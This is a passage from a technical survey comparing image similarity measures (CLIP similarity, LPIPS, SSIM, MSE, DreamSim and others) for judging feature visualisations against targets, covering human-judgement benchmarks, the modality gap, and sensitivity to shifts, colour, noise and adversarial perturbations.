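What those numbers preserve depends on the training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet and trained an image encoder together with a text encoder, which turns a caption into 512 numbers of its own. They used batches of 32,768 pairs. In each batch, the training raises the cosine between every image and its own caption and lowers the cosine between that image and the other 32,767 captions. If s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, the model's probability that caption j belongs to image i is

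p_ij = exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ).

Training maximises this probability for the correct pairs, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to images. The temperature τ is also learned, and ended at 1/100. Dividing by it magnifies small differences, so a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 (e⁵) times as likely.

### What the embedding can lose

The training rewards the image encoder for information that helps to pick out the right caption. "A dog with a tennis ball" fits a photograph equally well whether the ball is on the left or the right, and it fits many arrangements of the dog's spots. Radford and colleagues also cropped the training images at random, so the same caption could go with a dog in different parts of the frame. The loose captions and the cropping would both tend to make the embedding insensitive to exact position and fine detail.

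A single vector can lose an image's layout, as the numbers from the worked example show. Suppose the target has activations (3, 4) on its left side and (4, 3) on its right, and the visualisation has them the other way round. Equal-weight LPIPS gives a squared distance of 0.08 on each side, and so 0.08 for the layer. If a network instead added up each image's activations before comparing them, both images would give (7, 7), with a cosine similarity of 1. Summing is the extreme case, because it discards all information about position. CLIP doesn't simply add up its patches, and its position embeddings mean it can record their arrangement.

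There is some evidence on how close CLIP comes to that extreme. Fu and colleagues describe modern image embeddings as neglecting colour and layout, in contrast to their own measure. However, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP treats content as an unordered collection when it matches images to text, but not when it compares images with each other. If that is right, CLIP's image embeddings contain more information about how the parts of an image go together than its performance with captions suggests.

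Results on handwritten digits support the same conclusion. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify digits by comparing each image with written labels. It was right 88.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for a simple classifier working on the raw pixels. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features reached 99.2 per cent, so the features contained the information needed to tell digits apart, but the comparison with text used it poorly.

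### Whether two image embeddings can be compared at all

CLIP's training never compares one image with another, so researchers disagree about whether image-to-image cosines mean much. *Cross the Gap* (Mistretta, Baldrati et al., 2025) argues that such comparisons are inherently suboptimal. If two images each have a cosine of 0.3 with the same caption, that alone allows their cosine with each other to be anywhere from −0.82 to 1.

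To test this, they replaced one of the two images with an artificial word whose text embedding was as close as they could find to the image's embedding. Using this word to retrieve similar images improved retrieval on more than fifteen datasets.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that the argument considers only one caption. An embedding has 512 numbers, so its cosines with 512 suitably different captions determine it completely, just as two equations determine two unknowns. Once those cosines are fixed for every image, the cosines between images are fixed too. So if the image-to-text cosines are well calibrated, image similarities aren't arbitrary, though they may still not match human judgements of resemblance.

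In Herzog and Wang's experiments on an easy set of cat and dog photographs, ViT-B/16 scored 99.3 out of 100 for retrieving the right animal from a text query and 87.1 from an image query. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained only on images, scored 81.8 and 84.3, which suggests that the lower image-query score isn't due to a fault in how ViT-B/16 compares images. Herzog and Wang conclude that the image query is ambiguous. A cat on a sofa resembles a dog on a sofa in some ways, and the query doesn't specify which similarities matter. They think the artificial word helped because it reduced the image to its main subject.

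Their explanation fits the evidence better, and it suggests that the CLIP similarity between a visualisation and its target combines subject, setting, style and anything else the embedding records. A visualisation that shows the right animal could still score lower because it looks synthetic and the target is a photograph. Two visualisations of unrelated units could score higher because both look synthetic.

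### Why unrelated images score well above zero

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of 0. CLIP's image embeddings are much closer together than that because they occupy a narrow cone. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) computed the cosine between every pair of CLIP image embeddings for 5,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. The average was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05.

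Most of this has little to do with the photographs. Liang and colleagues found the same effect in networks with random weights, including one whose average cosine was 0.99, and with random noise as input. They proved that passing two inputs through a layer with random weights, then setting negative values to zero, will probably bring them closer in direction. Many such layers produce a cone before any training.

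A little algebra gives a way to read the compressed scale. For a large set of vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the squared length of their mean. An average of 0.47 therefore means that the embeddings share a common part of length 0.69. If every embedding consists of this common part plus a remainder at right angles to it, then

cosine = 0.47 + 0.53 · r,

where r is the cosine between the two remainders. A similarity of 0.80 sounds high, but it corresponds to an r of about 0.62, and a similarity of 0.47 corresponds to no specific resemblance at all.

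*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) gives an average of around 0.3, also for COCO photographs, so the value of 0.47 is not a constant of CLIP. Synthetic images may well have another baseline, so a study of feature visualisations needs to measure its own, using visualisations unrelated to the target. The same paper describes a correction that subtracts the mean embedding from each embedding and rescales the results to length 1, which brings the average cosine down to about zero. Unlike subtracting a baseline from the scores, this can change which of two visualisations ranks closer to the target.

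### Comparing a visualisation with words

The target is often only a word, as with the "feather" unit in a classifier's last layer. CLIP text alignment needs no target image, because it is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the visualisation and a written description. Its values are on a lower scale than those of CLIP image similarity.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used text alignment to grade captions for photographs. They never saw a negative cosine, and the values generally ranged from about 0 to 0.4. They multiplied the cosines by 2.5 to spread them over a more familiar range, so a CLIPScore of 0.75 is a cosine of 0.30. A cosine of 0.30 is near the top of the range for an image and a caption, but between two images it would be below the average for unrelated photographs in Liang and colleagues' test.

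This happens because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space, which is known as the modality gap. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of these regions. The square of this distance equals the average image-to-image cosine plus the average text-to-text cosine, minus twice the average image-to-text cosine. They report an image-to-image average of 0.47 and a text-to-text average of 0.51, so the average image-to-text cosine is about 0.15 if all three figures describe the same embeddings.

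Training does little to close the gap because only differences between cosines affect the probabilities. Suppose the right caption has a cosine of 0.3 with an image and every other caption in the batch has 0.1. The right caption gets a probability above 99.99 per cent, the same as if the values were 1.0 and 0.8. Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the two encoders starting out in different cones, which training then keeps apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) suggests instead that contrastive training produces the gap, because it was still there at the end of training in a simulation that removed the previously proposed causes. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder gets larger, so raw text alignment scores from two versions of CLIP aren't comparable.

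Comparing several descriptions of the same visualisation avoids part of the problem, because all the cosines are on the text scale. Hessel and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by pairing true captions with copies that had one noun swapped for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". CLIP scored the true caption higher 87.2 per cent of the time.

Probabilities computed from such a comparison can seem more conclusive than they are. If a visualisation has a cosine of 0.28 with "sea lions" and 0.22 with "broccoli", CLIP's temperature turns the difference into odds of about 400 to 1. But those odds only compare the two descriptions with each other, and both could describe the image poorly. Wording also matters. Hessel and colleagues got slightly better agreement with human ratings when they put "A photo depicts" before each caption, though that prefix doesn't fit feature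 visualisations, which aren't photos.

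## How well each measure predicts human judgements of similarity

The usual way to test a similarity measure is to show people a reference image and two alternatives, ask which alternative is closer, and count how often the measure gives the chosen image the smaller distance. Of the four measures, LPIPS does best on small patches with noise, blur and similar damage, and CLIP does best on whole images that differ in pose, layout and content. MSE and SSIM do much worse than LPIPS on both kinds of comparison.

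### Small damaged patches

Zhang and colleagues collected a large set of human similarity judgements, BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), and used part of it to calibrate LPIPS. Every image in BAPPS is a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. They chose small patches so that people would judge fine detail and pay little attention to what the image shows, and because full-size images vary too much for any practical number of judgements to cover.

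For each reference patch they took two altered versions, which came from three sources:

- Ordinary image editing, such as noise, blur, JPEG compression, colour changes, shifts and warps. There were 20 of these alterations and 308 combinations of two.
- 96 small neural networks, trained briefly on jobs such as removing noise or adding colour, which left the kinds of flaws that such networks tend to produce.
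- Real programs for enlarging images, sharpening blurred video, colouring greyscale pictures and generating in-between video frames.

People recruited online made about 484,000 choices, spending roughly three seconds on each. Five people judged each test example.

Because people often disagree, the scoring gives partial credit. If four people out of five choose the left patch, a measure that also prefers it earns 0.8, and a measure that prefers the other earns 0.2. If a fraction p of people choose one patch, two people picked at random agree with probability

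p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.68 for a four-to-one split. The score for people in the table below is this figure averaged over the test examples, so it isn't the maximum. A measure that always sided with the majority would do better, and Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, put that upper limit at about 80 per cent. Guessing gives 50.

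| Agreement with people (%) | Image editing | Neural networks | Real programs | Average of all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet, uncalibrated | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet, calibrated | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Pixel distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, so it ranks images in the same order as MSE. Four of the six test sets come from the real programs. These sets are the fairest test of calibrated LPIPS, because Zhang and colleagues fitted its weights to judgements of the other two kinds of alteration. On these sets, LPIPS's score is a little over halfway from SSIM's score to people's.

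The largest gap between LPIPS and the pixel measures is on image-editing patches. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because BAPPS includes shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle. AlexNet beat the best hand-designed formula they tested by 9 points on these patches, but only came close to it on TID2013, an older collection of distorted photographs.

SSIM scored lower than pixel distance on only one of the six test sets, the output of colouring programs, where it scored 58.1 against 63.5 for pixel distance and 65.3 for calibrated LPIPS. An SSIM computed on greyscale copies would be expected to do poorly on this set, because the copies discard colour.

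### A test with a right answer

People choosing between two patches can decide for themselves whether colour or sharpness matters more. To check that the choices reflected more than such preferences, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on just-noticeable differences. They showed two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second pause between them, and asked whether the two were the same. Three people judged each of 9,600 altered pairs, and 27.9 per cent of their answers were "same".

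A good measure should give its smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse. Mean average precision, the score for this test, is high when those pairs come first in a list sorted from smallest to largest distance. A random order would score roughly the fraction of pairs that people confuse.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) reports that on image editing, pixel distance scored 33.7, a multi-scale version of SSIM 36.2 and LPIPS 51.9. On the neural networks' output, they scored 58.2, 63.8 and 67.9 respectively. The order is the same as in the forced-choice test, and Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two tests across many measures. So the ranking on BAPPS probably doesn't depend much on how people interpreted the word "closer".

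### Whole images that vary in pose and layout

A feature visualisation is rarely a slightly damaged copy of its target. In the penguin experiment, for example, Bareeva and colleagues got a different bird in a similar pose. Fu and colleagues built a dataset of images that differ in this way, called NIGHTS (Novel Image Generations with Human-Tested Similarity).

Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written prompts, produced the images from prompts of the form "An image of a ..." followed by a category from standard photograph collections. Each example has a reference image and two alternatives, all generated from the same prompt. The three images share a category but can differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape, layout and the number of objects.

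Fu and colleagues started with 100,000 of these triplets and showed them to people in ten rounds. After each round they dropped the triplets on which people had disagreed. They also discarded every answer from people who failed a check question, in which one of the alternatives was the reference itself. This left 20,019 triplets, each with at least six votes, all in agreement. They used 2,120 of these for testing.

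The next table shows the results, along with Fu and colleagues' results on TID2013 and KADID-10k, another collection of damaged photographs. For those two collections, the table shows the rank correlation between each measure and people's average quality ratings. It uses PSNR in place of MSE because both rank the images in the same order. DINO is a vision transformer trained on images without captions, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP.

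| Measure | NIGHTS (% agreement) | TID2013 | KADID-10k |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 57.1 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SSIM | 57.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 70.7 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 82.2 | – | – |
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/32) | 87.6 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.1 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

With 2,120 test triplets, each NIGHTS figure has a margin of error of up to about 2 points. The differences between PSNR and SSIM, and between versions of CLIP (81.8 to 83.1), are too small to be meaningful. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap of more than 11 points between LPIPS and CLIP.

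Percentages on NIGHTS and BAPPS aren't directly comparable, because the maximum score is 100 on NIGHTS, where all the human judges agreed, and about 80 on BAPPS. As a share of the range from guessing to the maximum, SSIM scores about 44 per cent on BAPPS and 15 per cent on NIGHTS, and calibrated LPIPS scores 66 per cent on BAPPS and 41 per cent on NIGHTS.

DreamSim, Fu and colleagues' own measure, joins the embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP into one vector and takes the cosine, as CLIP similarity does. A combination of this kind agreed with people 90.8 per cent of the time without further training. Fu and colleagues then trained a small fraction of the networks' weights on about 16,000 NIGHTS triplets to make the image that people chose closer than the other by at least 0.05 wherever possible. The score of 96.2 comes from triplets not used in training, but they were of the same kind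 as the training triplets, so DreamSim has an advantage on NIGHTS like the one that calibrated LPIPS has on BAPPS.

Filtering for consensus made the answers reliable but removed about 80 per cent of the triplets. In many of those, one alternative presumably matched the reference in colour and the other in pose, and people weighed the two differently. Judging feature visualisations often involves the same kind of trade-off. The Dalmatian visualisation had the right fur in the wrong arrangement, and we can't tell from NIGHTS how people would rank it against an image with the wrong fur in the right arrangement.

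### Why the ranking changes

DINO scores far higher than SSIM on NIGHTS but about the same on TID2013. LPIPS beats DINO on both collections of damaged photographs but scores almost 20 points lower on NIGHTS. Each dataset contains only some kinds of difference, and detecting other kinds doesn't improve a measure's score. All versions of a photograph in TID2013 show the same scene, so a network that recognises the scene but overlooks the noise has little basis for telling them apart. The images in NIGHTS are all clean, so sensitivity to noise doesn't help there.

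Fu and colleagues also tested what influences each measure's scores. Using random triplets of everyday photographs from COCO, they checked how often each measure rated the image with the closer overall mix of colours as more similar to the reference. LPIPS did so 65.3 per cent of the time and OpenCLIP 54.1 per cent, which is close to chance.

THINGS, a third kind of dataset, tests knowledge of categories. People see photographs of three everyday objects and pick the odd one out. CLIP and OpenCLIP did better there than the other measures. Training on NIGHTS made networks agree less with people on THINGS but improved nearly all of them on BAPPS. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that people making quick judgements look at appearance more than category. However, the three images in a NIGHTS triplet always share a category, so training on them never rewards a network for telling categories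 apart. The result may therefore reflect how the dataset was built more than how people judge similarity.

BAPPS is the better guide for the drawn cross in the digit classifier, where a visualisation can be a near copy of its target, and LPIPS predicts human judgements best on that benchmark. NIGHTS is closer to the penguin case, and there DINO predicts human judgements best, followed by CLIP and then LPIPS.

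### Better classifiers and simpler formulas

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the better a network's features are for recognising objects, the better they predict human judgements of similarity. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training hundreds of classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and scoring them on BAPPS with the uncalibrated LPIPS formula. Agreement with human judgements rose with accuracy only among weak classifiers. It peaked among networks that classified 20 to 40 per cent of images correctly and fell as accuracy rose further.

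ResNet-6, which has only six layers, reached 69.1 per cent agreement, slightly above AlexNet's 68.9. ResNet-18 had a classification accuracy of 52.0 per cent and an agreement of 68.5. EfficientNet-B5 was the most extreme case, with a higher accuracy of 66.3 per cent but a lower agreement of 67.2. Stopping the training of a 200-layer ResNet after a few passes through the data raised its agreement from 67.6 to 69.5 per cent but made it much worse at classifying images.

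Kumar and colleagues looked for the reason and didn't find it. One idea was that good classifiers learn to ignore damage that doesn't change the subject, but networks with low agreement were not generally less sensitive to damage. The number of fine-grained classes and reliance on fine detail didn't explain the effect either.

Their finding is sometimes a reason to keep using AlexNet, but a weak one outside BAPPS. The differences are about 2 points on 64-pixel patches. On NIGHTS, the newer networks beat LPIPS with AlexNet by 11 points or more, although Fu and colleagues used a different formula for the newer networks.

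Severo and colleagues went further and did without a trained network. Their measure, LASI, describes each pixel by a list of weights, chosen to predict the pixels before it from their own neighbours. The program goes through an image in reading order. At pixel i it finds the list of weights w that minimises

Σ_{j<i} 0.8^{ℓ_ij} · (n_j · w − x_j)²,

where x_j is the value of an earlier pixel, n_j holds the values of that pixel's 12 nearest predecessors, and ℓ_ij is the distance between pixels i and j in rows plus columns. The factor 0.8^{ℓ_ij} makes nearby pixels count more. The LASI distance is the length of the difference between two images' weight lists, averaged over all pixels.

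LASI averages 68.4 per cent over the six BAPPS test sets, compared with 68.9 for uncalibrated AlexNet and 69.8 for the calibrated version. It scored 55.9 on just-noticeable differences in edited patches, above LPIPS. However, it misses some obvious differences. For example, halving every pixel value scales n_j and x_j equally and leaves the best weights unchanged, so LASI gives a distance of zero between a photograph and a much darker copy.

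Severo and colleagues also searched for failures by holding one measure's distance from a photograph fixed while changing the other's. For both LPIPS (here with VGG) and LASI, they found pairs of images that the measure placed at the same distance from the original, although one was plainly closer. They ask whether BAPPS is a valid benchmark beyond small patches, and their own results give reason to doubt it. If 12 neighbouring pixels are enough to nearly match AlexNet, a high BAPPS score is poor evidence that a measure can recognise an object such as a penguin.

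Using only some of a network's channels can also improve predictions. In *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2020) showed striped patterns to several classifiers and recorded how each channel's activation changed with the width and angle of the stripes. They scored channels highly if they were selective for angle and most sensitive at the stripe widths where human vision is also most sensitive. On photographs with several kinds of damage at once, the top 10 per cent of channels from a single AlexNet layer tracked people's quality ratings better than LPIPS did. For blurred photographs, 10 per cent of the first layer's channels (about six) was enough.

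LPIPS was still better on the BAPPS tests, for which Zhang and colleagues had calibrated it. Tariq and colleagues also found that the low-ranked channels carry more of the colour. Dropping these channels may be harmless when the distortion is blur, but it would be a poor choice for a target such as the Dalmatian with a green ball.

### Comparing images without fixed positions

Some evidence suggests that LPIPS agrees less well with people because it compares only matching positions. DISTS, a related measure that uses VGG and also compares texture across the whole image, scored 86.0 per cent on NIGHTS, 15 points above LPIPS with AlexNet and also above CLIP. Part of the gain may come from the different network. Kumar and colleagues kept the network the same and averaged each channel over the whole patch before comparing, which raised ResNet-6's score on BAPPS from 69.1 to 69.7 per cent. A small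 gain is unsurprising, since most BAPPS patches are at least roughly aligned.

Song, Liu and Shou, in *DiffSim*, a conference paper from 2025, approach the problem differently. They pass both images through Stable Diffusion and use its attention layers, in which each position collects information from other positions with related content. For images A and B, they compute

cos( attn(Q_A, K_A, V_A), attn(Q_A, K_B, V_B) ).

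The program compares each position's query in Q_A with the keys in the K terms, and closer matches give more weight to the corresponding information in the V terms. The first part rebuilds A's features from A, and the second rebuilds them from B. A patch of spotted fur in A can therefore match spotted fur anywhere in B. The program repeats the calculation with the images swapped and averages the two results.

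Song and colleagues report that DiffSim is among the best measures on two collections of human judgements. It also led on two benchmarks they built, one of 508 artistic styles with four images each and the other of generated variants of 299 fictional characters. But they tried different layers and noise levels for every task and reported the best result, which gives DiffSim an advantage over measures with fixed settings. Shallow layers worked better for style and deep layers for content, so the best layer depends on the kind of similarity being measured.

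### Drawings and charts

Most of this evidence comes from photographs or images that look like them, but feature visualisations usually look different. Fu and colleagues' retrieval experiments give some idea of how the rankings change when the images aren't all photographs. They used each measure to find an image's nearest neighbours and asked people which result was most similar. Among ordinary photographs, people preferred DreamSim's results, with DINO's second. In a collection that included sketches and cartoons, DreamSim was again first, with 36.8 per cent of the choices, but OpenCLIP came second with 28.7 per cent and DINO got 19.5 per cent.

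A similar change occurred when the measures had to match sketches with photographs of the same object. DINO and LPIPS did poorly because they tended to return photographs with white or grey backgrounds, while OpenCLIP did much better. A visualisation and a photographic target also differ in style, so CLIP-like embeddings may be a safer choice for such pairs than DINO's lead on NIGHTS suggests.

*Seeing Eye to AI?* (Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2025) tested LPIPS-style measures using five network architectures, including AlexNet, against human judgements of charts from two earlier studies. In the first, people had sorted scatterplots into groups. Some of the networks reproduced these groups better than a multi-scale SSIM whose settings had been fitted to the same scatterplots, even though the networks had never trained on charts.

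The second study covered simpler symbols that differed in size, colour or shape. The network measures did well on size but poorly on colour and shape. Long and colleagues suspect that these measures mainly capture how marks are spread over the image, while people also consider factors such as a colour's cultural associations. Training the networks on artistically restyled photographs, which should make them rely more on shape, made no significant difference. The weakness on shape matters for feature visualisation because viewers often recognise the subject by its outline.

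### Judgements of visualisations and their targets

None of the datasets described here pairs a feature visualisation with its target image. In the closest experiment, Fu and colleagues started from random noise and changed the image until its embedding matched that of a target photograph. The images made with DreamSim look closer to the targets in colour, shape and subject than those made with DINO or OpenCLIP, but Fu and colleagues present them as examples and report no human ratings.

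The agreement rates show how often a measure agrees with people about which of two images is closer to the same reference. This is the evidence needed to compare two visualisation methods on one target. Averaging LPIPS over many targets also assumes that a distance of 0.5 looks equally large for every target, which forced-choice tests don't check. The rank correlations on TID2013 and KADID-10k come closer to testing this because they cover ratings of many photographs, but the rated images are all damaged copies of those photographs.

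Collecting the missing judgements would be cheap. Fu and colleagues paid about one US cent per choice. At that rate, it would cost about $50 to have ten people compare each of 500 pairs of visualisations with their targets. Keeping the split votes would show where people disagree about what counts as close.

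## How each measure responds to controlled changes in an image

A controlled test alters only one property of an image and records how much the score changes. A feature visualisation usually differs from its target in several ways, so these tests help to identify which difference caused a poor score and whether a good score is strong evidence of resemblance.

### Shifts of a few pixels

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, first tested whether people notice small shifts in an image. They cropped a square of 256 by 256 pixels from each of 50 photographs and a second square from up to 9 pixels further along, then asked 30 people whether the two were the same. The viewers knew that a pair might contain a shift, but they still answered "same" 80.7 per cent of the time for a shift of 1 pixel, 56.0 per cent for 2 pixels and 26.7 per cent for 5.

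Ghildyal and Liu then used BAPPS, the collection of small damaged patches. They moved both altered patches in each example sideways, left the reference in place, and counted how often the measure's ranking of the two patches reversed.

| Rankings reversed (%) | 64-pixel images, shift of 1 | 64-pixel images, shift of 3 | 256-pixel images, shift of 1 | 256-pixel images, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
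| MSE | 12.3 | 28.8 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| SSIM | 13.1 | 32.7 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 6.8 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

On the larger images, a 1-pixel shift reverses which of two patches is rated closer to the reference almost as often under LPIPS as under MSE. LPIPS does better with longer shifts, which triple the rate of reversals for MSE but raise it by only a third for LPIPS. Some of these reversals are harmless, because two patches that are about equally close to the reference will swap places after almost any change.

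*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports a similar test on just-noticeable differences. After a 2-pixel shift, a multi-scale SSIM lost about 18 points of mean average precision, uncalibrated LPIPS with AlexNet lost 7 and calibrated LPIPS lost 3. Calibration may help because it switches off most channels in AlexNet's first layer, which has the finest spatial resolution.

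The remaining sensitivity arises because AlexNet's first layer applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. After a 1-pixel shift, the filters land on different parts of a fine pattern, so their activations can change abruptly instead of shifting with the image, an effect called aliasing. Ghildyal and Liu applied the filters at every pixel, blurred the result slightly, and then kept every fourth position. They treated the pooling steps in much the same way.

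In a like-for-like comparison on 256-pixel images, the repair to LPIPS cut reversals after a 1-pixel shift from 2.87 to 0.57 per cent, while agreement with people fell only slightly, from 70.65 to 70.48 per cent. LPIPS still depends on position, though, and a wheel on the wrong side of a visualisation is displaced by much more than 3 pixels.

### The right object elsewhere and the wrong object in place

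For larger displacements, we can work out the effect from the formulas alone. Suppose the target shows a dark object with a pixel value of 0.2 on a light background of 0.8, and the object covers 30 per cent of the frame. If a visualisation reproduces the object exactly but places it so far away that it no longer overlaps its original position, 60 per cent of the pixels are wrong by 0.6, and MSE is 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.216.

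Another visualisation contains a different object in the original place, with an outline that differs from the target's on 5 per cent of the frame. Its MSE is 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018, which is twelve times lower. A uniform image at the target's average brightness has an MSE of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.36, or about 0.076. MSE therefore ranks the wrong object closest to the target, followed by the blank image and then the right object.

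SSIM gives the same ranking. Away from edges, a window scores 1 if its brightness matches the target's and 0.47 if it doesn't, so the wrong object scores about 0.97 and the displaced object about 0.68. Real objects have internal texture, which lowers both scores.

LPIPS also compares matching positions, so in most layers it would compare the displaced object with empty background. CLIP similarity depends more on the subject, but a shared setting can also raise it, as in Herzog and Wang's cat and dog test.

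### The right texture in the wrong arrangement

Rearranged texture is a harder case because the spots in a Dalmatian's fur have no correct positions. MSE, SSIM and LPIPS penalise spots that don't line up with the target's. DISTS penalises them less because it compares whole-image averages, although its structure term still depends on position.

A whole-image average suits a picture that consists entirely of one texture. Most photographs have different textures in different places, so Ding and colleagues developed a local version, A-DISTS. For each patch of a layer's activations it computes the dispersion index,

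γ = σ² / μ,

the variance of the activations divided by their mean. Texture spreads evenly and tends to give a low γ, while an isolated edge or eye gives a high one. A fitted curve turns γ into a probability p that the patch is texture, and the patch then scores

p · l + (1 − p) · s,

where l compares average activations and s compares their pattern, much as in SSIM. In a patch of fur, p is high, so the spots can move without much penalty. In a patch with an eye, the position matters. For a target like the Dalmatian with a tennis ball, this is closer to what a viewer would want than any of the four standard measures, although Ding and colleagues tested it on damaged and enlarged photographs and not on visualisations.

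### Colour and fine noise

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied tests from vision research to 34 measures, which did not include CLIP similarity. The researchers compared a uniform grey image with one that contained faint stripes, varied the stripes' width and contrast, and checked whether each measure's scores followed the point at which people begin to see the stripes.

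People are most sensitive to patterns that repeat two to four times per degree of visual angle, which is every 15 to 30 pixels at the viewing distance that Hammou and colleagues assumed. MSE reacts equally to patterns of every width, because a wave of amplitude a adds a²/2 to the error whether it is coarse or fine. SSIM reacts most to very fine patterns. This fits its small 11-pixel window, in which a wide stripe produces only a gentle slope. On a scale where 1 means perfect correlation with human thresholds, SSIM scored 0.06, LPIPS with AlexNet 0.39, PSNR (which stands in for MSE) 0.43 and multi-scale SSIM 0.68.

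These thresholds apply to patterns that people can barely see. At high contrast, stripes of different widths look about equally strong, so MSE, which responds evenly to them, is roughly right for the bold textures of a typical visualisation. None of the measures matched human perception at both low and high contrast. However, optimisation often leaves fine grain, which SSIM is likely to penalise more than a viewer would.

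Busy surroundings also hide noise, an effect called masking. Hammou and colleagues added a faint pattern to an image that already contained stripes or random noise. LPIPS with AlexNet followed human thresholds well, scoring 0.88 on stripes and 0.84 on noise, while SSIM scored 0.48 and 0.57. SSIM's weak result is a little surprising, because its formula divides the error by local contrast.

The colour test used grey, red–green and yellow–violet patterns whose contrast people had judged to be equal. LPIPS generally gave the coloured patterns larger distances than the grey ones. LPIPS may therefore overstate the mismatch when a visualisation has the right shapes in the wrong hues, whereas a greyscale SSIM does not detect it.

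### Changes too small to see

In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested recent encoders against adversarial perturbations, which are tiny image changes computed to mislead the encoders. They changed each pixel value in the reference image of each NIGHTS triplet by at most 4 levels out of 255, using the scoring network's gradient to find the change most likely to reverse its ranking.

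| Measure | Agreement on NIGHTS (%) | After the perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (ViT-B/16) | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenCLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 90.2 | 1.1 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 |
| Robust CLIP, trained without labels (ConvNeXt-B) | 90.6 | 74.3 |
| Robust CLIP, trained with labels (ConvNeXt-B) | 92.3 | 81.9 |

A score near zero means that Croce and colleagues could reverse almost any ranking. DreamSim agrees with people more often, but this did not protect it. R-LPIPS and LipSim are earlier attempts at a more robust measure. R-LPIPS agrees with people about as often as ordinary LPIPS does on NIGHTS, while LipSim, which learned from DreamSim, scores 11 points lower than DreamSim.

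The robust versions of CLIP come from a short extra round of training. In the variant without labels, a copy φ of the image encoder learns to minimise

max over δ of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where φ_orig is the original encoder, x is a clean image and δ is any change within the 4-level limit. The copy has to give a disturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. The other variant learns to classify disturbed images correctly.

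Agreement with people went up here, although robustness usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses meaningless fine patterns and makes the encoder rely more on shape, as people do. The robust versions were less accurate at classifying undisturbed photographs. Extra training on NIGHTS raised agreement on that benchmark to about 95 per cent. However, in a content filter that gives each picture the label of its most similar neighbour, it reduced the share of safe images that the label-free version recognised from 88.6 to 78.4 per cent.

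The best comparison of LPIPS, MSE and SSIM is in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023). Ghildyal and Liu took 12,227 BAPPS examples on which all five human judges had agreed, and altered the patch that the measure ranked closer by no more than about 4 levels out of 255. Before the change, LPIPS with AlexNet matched the judges' ranking on 92 per cent of the examples, SSIM on 81 per cent and MSE on 80 per cent. Afterwards the order was reversed, with MSE at 61 per cent, SSIM at 38 per cent and LPIPS at 20 per cent.

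MSE was the most robust measure because its square root is a true distance, so changing every pixel by at most 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1) can't change that square root by more than 0.015. The neural networks used in LPIPS and CLIP similarity have no such limit unless they are designed to have one.

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) show in *E-LPIPS* that LPIPS can make large errors. They searched for images that differed very little from a photograph in their pixels but had the largest possible LPIPS distance from it. With VGG as the scoring network, the distance reached 3.1 times the average between unrelated photographs in their collection, although a viewer could hardly see the change. They also did the reverse, pulling an image towards a quite different photograph while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no greater than that of a slightly noisy copy. The results looked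 very different from the original.

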